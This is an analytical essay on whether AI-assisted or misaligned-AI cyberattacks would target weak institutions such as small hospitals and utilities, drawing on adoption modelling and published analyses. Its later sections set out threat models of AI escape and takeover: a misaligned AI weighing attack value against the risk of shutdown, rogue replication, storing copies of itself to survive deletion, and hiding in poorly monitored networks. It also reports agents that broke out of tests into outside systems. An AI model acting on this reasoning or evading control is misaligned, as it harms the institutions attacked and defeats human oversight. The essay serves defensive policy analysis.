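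The buffer would be longer if companies delayed the release of freely available AI models, or if researchers predicted a dangerous ability before the first AI model had it. A reliable warning six months ahead would extend a six-month buffer to a year. In the adoption model, this would protect about 300 more hospitals if adoption takes six years and about 2,400 more if it takes one year.

Toner's suggestions for using the buffer include a large program to educate the operators of critical infrastructure and help them rework their security. This is worth doing, but such work spreads slowly, as electronic records did in hospitals, and it would barely have begun by the end of a buffer of 4 to 7 months. Toner's suggestion to build new AI abilities into widely used defensive software before attackers can get them fits that timeframe better. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short and that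 changing how infrastructure operators work may be too hard.

Toner also says that the argument does not cover AI takeover. Judging by the hospital model, one reason it can't simply carry over is that defenders have a head start on human attackers because companies restrict their best AI models. If the attacker is a company's newest AI model, acting against the company's wishes, it may have the ability before any outside defender does. The head start is then zero, and 5,400 of the 6,000 hospitals are exposed no matter how fast they would have adopted defenses. Defenses that hospitals had already installed with the help of earlier AI models would still help, which is another reason to start early.

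Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, share Toner's doubts about long-term restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones, and conclude that the urgent priority is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their main example is the internet worm. Companies countered worms by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically and getting better at patching, rather than by restricting access to computers.

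Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the speed of human and organizational change, more than AI's abilities, will decide how fast AI transforms society. The history of hospital records strongly supports their view of institutions. But slow change is reassuring mainly to people worried about AI taking jobs. In security it holds back defenders, because, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note, an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organization to adopt AI. They expect hospitals, schools and small government agencies to be at real risk. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks.

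So their premises, a short gap and slow institutions, lead to the top rows of the table. They don't claim otherwise, and they describe the federal government as bad at the patient, many-sided work that resilience needs. HITECH is some evidence that the government can do such work, though slowly, when it spends enough.

Judging by the model, Kapoor and Narayanan are also a little too quick to dismiss a delay of a few months. Extending a six-month head start by three months protects 1,500 more hospitals when adoption takes one year, but only about 140 more when it takes six. Each extra month is therefore worth more when defenses can spread faster, so restrictions and resilience don't only compete for attention. The number of hospitals protected isn't enough to decide whether the delay justifies the burden on everyone who wants to use the restricted AI models.

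### Limiting the damage

All these calculations count who has a defense. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer chain of events, from the use of an AI system to an initial harm, then its wider impact. Society can intervene at each point. It can avoid the dangerous use, for example by making attackers fear prosecution. It can defend, so that an attack fails. Or it can remedy, so that a successful attack does less damage, for example with backup power, spare equipment and rehearsed repair plans.

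The third option looks good in the model. Suppose again that 4,900 hospitals are exposed after a year and adoption is on the six-year curve. If better backups halved the damage from each successful attack, total damage would fall as much as if about 2,400 of those hospitals had gotten the defense. Adoption alone would need another two and a half years to protect that many. Hospitals have to adopt backups too, and a rural hospital may be as slow to buy them as anything else. But some backups can be shared across a region, and paper forms and a yearly drill are cheap. All of these measures help whichever flaw the attacker used, and whether the attacker was a person or an AI.

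Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle: identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. They write that the cycle can stall when people don't know about the risk or the remedy, when institutions lack money and skill, or when countries fail to cooperate. Even after the dangers of smoking were widely understood, measures against it took decades.

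Governments have published plenty of warnings about AI-assisted attacks, and the recommended responses are mostly well known. The cycle stalls when small hospitals and towns have to carry them out, and again at measurement, because nobody counts how many small institutions have an AI defense that works. The model's starting figure of 10 percent is therefore a guess.

Bernardi and colleagues also want governments to encourage AI companies to use their lead for defense, so that the most advanced models find and fix flaws faster than widely available models can exploit them. Project Glasswing later tried a very similar approach. Its results so far suggest that defenders can stay ahead of attackers more easily in finding flaws than in fixing them.

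### Who gets the benefit

Asking whether AI favors attackers or defenders overall may be a mistake. Lohn collected nine published arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, nine that defenders do, and 48 claims about the nature of cyber conflict, then considered how AI might change each. Some advantages grow, some shrink and some stay the same. Lohn doubts that a single balance between attack and defense can be defined, because people mean different things by it, such as the money each side spends, the damage done or how easily one country can threaten another.

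The adoption figures fit this well. Defenders outpace attackers in nearly every hospital when the system is an email service that its supplier updates within months, but almost nowhere when it is an old scanner on the hospital-record timetable. The same hospital can have both. Lohn also observes that the organization under attack is often not the one defending it, which helps a clinic with a capable supplier. But the clinic has to defend any equipment that no supplier looks after, and Lohn notes that smaller organizations can't afford large security teams or the most talented people.

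In their October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron warn that attackers could benefit from AI first, then describe four overlapping phases in which defenders might catch up. First, AI makes the people who look for flaws more productive. Next, finding flaws becomes a routine service that companies can buy. Then software makers build AI into their development process, so it fixes many flaws before the software reaches customers. Finally, organizations use AI to find and patch flaws in the software they run without waiting for its maker.

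The essay describes all of this as speculation. The first three phases already describe part of what the largest companies do, and they help a hospital through better products. The fourth would help most with a scanner whose maker has gone out of business. But it would also demand the most from the hospital, which would have to accept a patch that no manufacturer had tested and perhaps take the blame if it failed. The essay also raises these questions of correctness and liability. If the first three phases spread through products and the fourth spreads hospital by hospital, the weakest places could wait many years for the phase they need most.

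A hospital without the new defenses faces improved attackers with its old protection. It could also be attacked more often as other hospitals adopt the defenses, because attackers may move on to those still exposed. Suppose, for illustration, that criminals have the staff to carry out 60 successful attacks a year on 6,000 exposed hospitals, so each hospital has a 1 percent chance of being a victim. If half the hospitals get a defense that works and the criminals keep up their pace, the chance for each remaining hospital rises to 2 percent. If only 600 are still exposed, it rises to 10 percent.

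Criminals might give up before that point, since the remaining hospitals would be the poorest. The example also assumes that attackers are short of labor, and AI is removing that shortage. If attackers can attack every exposed hospital, protecting one no longer puts its neighbors at greater risk, because their risk is already at its maximum.

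## Whether a misaligned AI would start with the weak points

The criminals in these examples want money, so a hospital with none is a poor target even if it is easy to break into. An AI trying to survive or gain power might consider the same hospital a better target.

A criminal attacks when the expected payoff exceeds the cost, or p × V > c. For such an AI, V is whatever the target adds to its chances of reaching its goal, and the biggest cost may be that people notice the AI and shut it down. If q is the chance that an attempt leads to this, and L is what the AI would lose, the condition becomes

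p × V > c + q × L

Criminals face something similar, but a gang that fails in one network can usually try another, whereas an AI with only one copy of itself may not get a second try.

This example uses invented numbers and ignores c because AI labor is cheap. An undetected AI would lose 100 units if it were exposed. A successful attack on a clinic is worth 1 unit to it, and an attempt has a 90 percent chance of success and a 2 percent chance of exposure. The expected gain is 0.9 units and the expected loss is 2, so the AI should leave the clinic alone. A successful attack on a data center is worth 50 units, and an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and a 4 percent chance of exposure. The expected gain is 5 units and the expected loss is 4, so the AI should try the data center, even though it will probably fail.

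Now suppose the AI expects its developer to replace it next month, so it has only 10 units to lose. Both attacks become worthwhile, but the data center is still the better target. The AI would therefore start with a clinic only if the clinic held something it needed, however easy the clinic was to enter.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a 2025 analysis of whether defensive AI could stop a hostile one, gives three reasons an AI might attack early, even if it would probably fail. It might expect to be shut down anyway, have a goal much smaller than taking over the world, or overestimate its chances. An AI like this seems more likely to attack a clinic than an AI that plans well and can wait.

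### What a weak institution has to offer

Nobody seems to have surveyed what small institutions hold that would be useful to an AI, so the entries in this table are rough judgments:

| What an AI might want | Small hospital | Town | Small water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Little: office computers and a few servers | Little | Almost none |
| Money | Some, mostly owed to staff and suppliers | Some, from taxes and fees | Little |
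| Passwords and trusted links | Many: larger hospitals, insurers, suppliers | Some: county and state systems | Few, mainly contractors |
| A place to go unnoticed | Good | Good | Good |
| Power to disrupt services | Serious but local | Moderate and local | Serious but local |

Discussions of computing power usually start with *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Rogue replication* means that AI systems outside anyone's control copy themselves, earn money and use it to run more copies. METR found no decisive barrier to these systems growing into a large population. They would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 percent of the income from business email scams, in which someone posing as a boss or supplier gets a company to pay the wrong account. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, $100 million would rent about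 5,700 specialized AI chips around the clock for a year, whereas a small hospital probably owns few or none.

Ordinary office computers are poorly suited to running a large AI model. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make it up) takes up 500 gigabytes if each parameter needs half a byte. Running one copy would take 63 clinic computers with 8 gigabytes of free memory each, and they would have to exchange data constantly. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) discuss AI weapons that escape human control and spread across many networks. They accept that delays and limited bandwidth would slow a model divided up like this, but expect engineers to overcome much of the problem within a few years.

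Storing a model is much easier than running it, since a 500-gigabyte model fits on one cheap hard drive. A stored copy can't do anything by itself, but it might let an AI return after people shut it down elsewhere. An AI that came from an open-weight model wouldn't need a stored copy, because anyone can download the original again. This matters more now than it did at the time of METR's analysis, because open-weight models have become much better at hacking.

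Attacking small institutions would also be a slow way for an AI to raise money. Based on Verizon's ransom figures, a successful attack brings in roughly $43,000 on average, counting the victims who don't pay. An AI would need about 2,300 successful attacks to collect $100 million in a year, or six every day. That many attacks would be very hard to miss. Email scams against larger companies, or ordinary paid work done under a false name, look like better options.

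A small hospital's passwords and trusted links are probably the most useful things it has to an attacker, but their value depends on what they give access to. If a rural hospital's account at a larger one can only open the records of shared patients, an intruder who steals it hasn't gained much. An AI trying to reach thousands of hospitals would do better to attack a shared supplier like Change Healthcare, where criminals needed only one badly protected login. Some of the most valuable weak points are therefore probably forgotten accounts inside very large companies.

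Small networks make good hiding places. In Littleton, intruders went unnoticed for ten months. Dubber and Lazar argue that defenses are so uneven that even a noisy group of AI copies could at least partly escape detection. But their examples of large data transfers that nobody caught in time include breaches at the insurer Anthem and at AT&T. If an AI can hide in a company that size, it has less reason to hide in a clinic, where the computers are slower and someone may switch them off at night.

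Small institutions also matter a lot to the people who depend on them, since an attack can divert ambulances to other hospitals or force a town to boil its water. But the small water systems, which are most of the community systems, together supply only about a fifth of the population. An AI trying to cause widespread chaos would have to disrupt thousands of small systems at once or attack a much smaller number of large ones.

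A misaligned AI might not want chaos, since an AI that runs in data centers has a strong reason to keep the electricity on. Dubber and Lazar worry about an exception, an AI that a government built to threaten other countries' power, fuel and water. If it escaped, it might keep attacking utilities because its makers designed it to. The multipolar analysis also describes a "blitz" in which an AI attacks power, finance and communications, hoping that collapse and extortion will give it time to gather resources.

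### How AIs of human ability might win

Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, is about whether AIs would succeed if they attacked humanity, leaving aside why they would attack. Karnofsky thinks they could, even if no single AI were smarter than a capable person, because there could be so many of them.

The argument starts with an AI that can do anything a remote worker can do. Training such an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computing power needed to train the first one could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money, buy more computing power and find ways to run more copies on the same machines.

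In this story, companies run many AIs for profit, so the AIs don't need to break in anywhere to become numerous. But they are vulnerable, because people could shut down the few places where most of the servers are. Karnofsky therefore expects them to seek a headquarters, meaning property and servers that people can't easily switch off. They might recruit human allies to rent the servers, or deceive a company into thinking its AIs were still working for it.

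A rural hospital isn't much use for either plan. It could matter later, when the AIs might try to infiltrate enough computers worldwide to disable or control most other people's equipment. Until then, Karnofsky expects them to behave well most of the time, much as revolutionaries avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. A patient AI therefore seems likely to avoid breaking into a clinic that has little to offer.

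### Whether friendly AIs would protect the weak points

If AIs can attack a clinic without its staff noticing, other AIs could perhaps defend it unnoticed too. Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that even powerful, well-behaved AIs would fail to protect the world in many scenarios. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI as capable as people across most kinds of work.) The reasons include an advantage for attackers, limited resources and people's lack of trust in the good AIs.

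If a hospital doesn't trust an AI to restart its servers or disconnect its machines, the AI can only give advice, however capable it is. The hospital may be right to refuse, because its staff can't easily tell a well-behaved AI from one that is pretending. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity or a more resilient society would solve the wider problem, and considers drastic measures such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI.

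The law also limits defenders more than attackers. According to the multipolar analysis, a defensive AI has to obey the law because the people who control it are liable for what it does. If a security company runs the AI, it can protect its clients' machines but may have few rights on anyone else's. If the police run it, they can act only after a crime and within their own territory. So if a hostile AI has left a copy of itself on the server of a clinic that isn't a client, the defender may have to wait for the clinic's part-time IT employee to respond.

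These limits aren't absolute. In April 2021 the US Justice Department announced that a court had allowed the FBI to remove intruders' tools from hundreds of Exchange email servers whose owners hadn't removed them. But the FBI did not patch the servers, and it acted more than a month after Microsoft released the patches. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* acknowledges that defenders also have legal advantages, such as money, staff, public credibility and help from the authorities, and concludes that the overall balance is uncertain.

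Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more hopeful. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, has one ending in which misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin's main objection in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) is that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defenses stay about the same.

Buterin expects software security to favor defenders eventually. If anyone can use an AI that finds flaws, developers will use it to fix their programs before release. Some flaws would remain where it is hard to specify what the software should do, or in parts that don't matter for security, but not in the systems that keep people alive. Defenses also don't have to be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position to lose. Buterin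 therefore wants to make potential victims harder to hurt ("armor the sheep") and rely less on hunting down every attacker.

The problem for small hospitals is the period before that end state. Buterin concedes that many of the countermeasures may look unrealistic to deploy quickly, but replies that if the strongest AI can fill the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors and air filters in buildings. Though this is a fair reply to *AI 2027*, it doesn't help much while AI can break into a hospital but can't replace its old scanners. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) also predicts that defenders will have the advantage in the long term, after a more dangerous short term in which many systems can't be patched or nobody patches them.

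In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo replies that Buterin's defenses need a strong AI that is loyal to people, and the scenario doesn't have one. The misaligned AIs and the companies that run them would build most of the defensive technology, and could leave out whatever might stop them. An unhackable power grid wouldn't be enough to protect France, he argues, because France would still have to defeat an army of robots. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thinks friendly AIs could still mount a defense if they were six months behind, because a takeover and the physical defenses against it would both take years.

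Software moves faster than factories and robots, though Davidson may be right about those. In the model of 6,000 hospitals, if defenders start six months late, about 90 percent of the hospitals stay exposed for the full six months.

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether at least one of the strongest AIs would be on people's side. If none is, patching clinics' computers probably won't change who wins. If some are, they would have to protect a world that still relies on many old machines, and those weak points could make that much harder.

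### Why an AI might skip them

Attacking a small institution would gain the AI little and might expose it. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026, some people called it a "warning shot", according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). An AI that hoped to take over would presumably avoid alerting people just to gain control of a few office computers.

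How much a warning helps depends on whether anyone recognizes it and acts on it. A break-in at a small hospital would look like one more ransomware attack unless someone investigated it carefully, and small hospitals are poorly equipped to do that. Even clear warnings can lead to little action. No new federal rules followed the July attacks on water systems, for example. In the discussion that Kokotajlo started, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that a first disaster would lead to massive investment in defenses.

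A capable AI also may not need the weak points. It might attack a large data center directly, or already be running in one its developer owns. Weak points would then matter most to an AI that can break into a clinic but not a well-defended company. AIs may not stay at that level for long, judging by how fast models advanced in the British AI Security Institute's tests during 2026.

The economist Hal Varian's model in *System Reliability and Free Riding* helps show when a target's low value is enough to protect it. A defender pays c per unit of effort and gets v if the system keeps working, while an attacker pays d per unit and gets w if the system fails. If c/v is smaller than d/w, the attacker gives up, and the defender needs only enough effort to keep the attacker from trying. A clinic cares a great deal about its computers, but an AI might hardly care about them, so w would be tiny and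 the AI should stay away.

But that result assumes the defender can put in as much effort as it takes. A clinic with one part-time IT employee may not be able to. And if AI makes d tiny as well, a low w no longer protects the clinic.

### When one weak point is enough

Varian mainly studies groups whose members each put some effort into keeping a shared system safe, and compares them to people building a city's walls. In the *total effort* case, safety depends on the sum of everyone's work. In the *weakest link* case, it depends on the lowest point of the wall. In the *best shot* case, there are several walls and only the highest one matters. Adding more people with different costs makes the system safer in the total effort case but less safe in the weakest link case, because a larger group is more likely to include someone whose costs are very high.

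The objection that small institutions hold too little is strongest for resources that add up, such as computing power and money. Suppose small hospitals, towns and utilities together have 1 percent of the computing power an AI could use. An AI that captured all of it would still lack the other 99 percent, so securing the large data centers would matter far more. As in Varian's total effort case, one careless clinic hardly changes the total.

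An AI that has already spread could survive if even one network failed to remove it. Dubber and Lazar point out that defenders can't be certain they have finished until they have found every piece. If an AI had left copies in 1,000 networks, and each network independently had a 99 percent chance of removing its copy, the chance of removing them all would be about 1 in 23,000. With a 99.99 percent chance in each network, that chance would be about 90 percent. The AI's survival could therefore depend on the slowest few institutions, even if they owned almost nothing of value.

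A surviving copy of the AI would still need computing power and money to grow again, and the large companies matter most for getting both. Weak points therefore seem more likely to help a misaligned AI prolong a fight than to help it take over.

If a larger hospital trusts every connection from a rural clinic, the clinic is a weakest link, and the security of both depends on it. If a firewall admits only the few connections the two need, a break-in at the clinic does most of its damage to the clinic. That is closer to the "weakest target" game, in which an attacker hits only the least protected target. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* adds this game to Varian's three cases. Dubber and Lazar recommend this kind of separation for critical infrastructure, along with manual controls and paper backups. Few small institutions can match a large company's defenses, but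 the large company can at least restrict the connections it accepts from them.

Detection is closer to a best shot problem, where the result depends on the strongest defender. If one company with excellent monitoring catches a misaligned AI, it can warn everyone, including a clinic with weak monitoring. But every other institution still has to check its own machines after the warning, so cleanup is again a weakest link problem.

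The multipolar analysis applies similar reasoning to whole areas of technology. Under its "single domain theorem", defenders lose if attackers can win in just one area that is sufficient for takeover, even if the defenders succeed in all the others. A deadly enough biological weapon might be sufficient, but control of every small hospital's computers probably would not be.

### What AI systems have attacked so far

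No observed case settles whether a misaligned AI would start with the weak points. *OpenAI says its AI went rogue and launched 'unprecedented' cyber-attack* (Cress, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models chose Hugging Face because it seemed likely to have the test answers. This supports the view that AIs go after what they need. An Anthropic model got into an unrelated, poorly secured machine, which suggests that AIs may also go wherever it is easiest to get in.

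YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reports another case, in which Australia is investigating an OpenAI agent that opened nonpublic files and wrote files to an internal government server. The agents in OpenAI's tests were looking for data, so they too may have chosen targets for the data stored there. Coleman's newsletter post *AI Agents Already Escaped Their Cages* (2026) says Google has confirmed similar breaches by one of its models.

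These AIs were trying to finish tasks people had given them, and the task largely determined where they looked. As far as anyone has reported, none was trying to survive a shutdown or gain power. Attacks in which people direct an AI are no better evidence, because those people want money or secrets.

AI companies could make the next case more informative by publishing a list of every machine the escaped model tried to enter, in order, including failed attempts. If the model tried well-defended targets first and weak ones only after failing, that would suggest it chose targets by their value. If it tried every machine it could reach and got into those that had no password, small institutions would have more reason to worry, even though the model hadn't singled them out.
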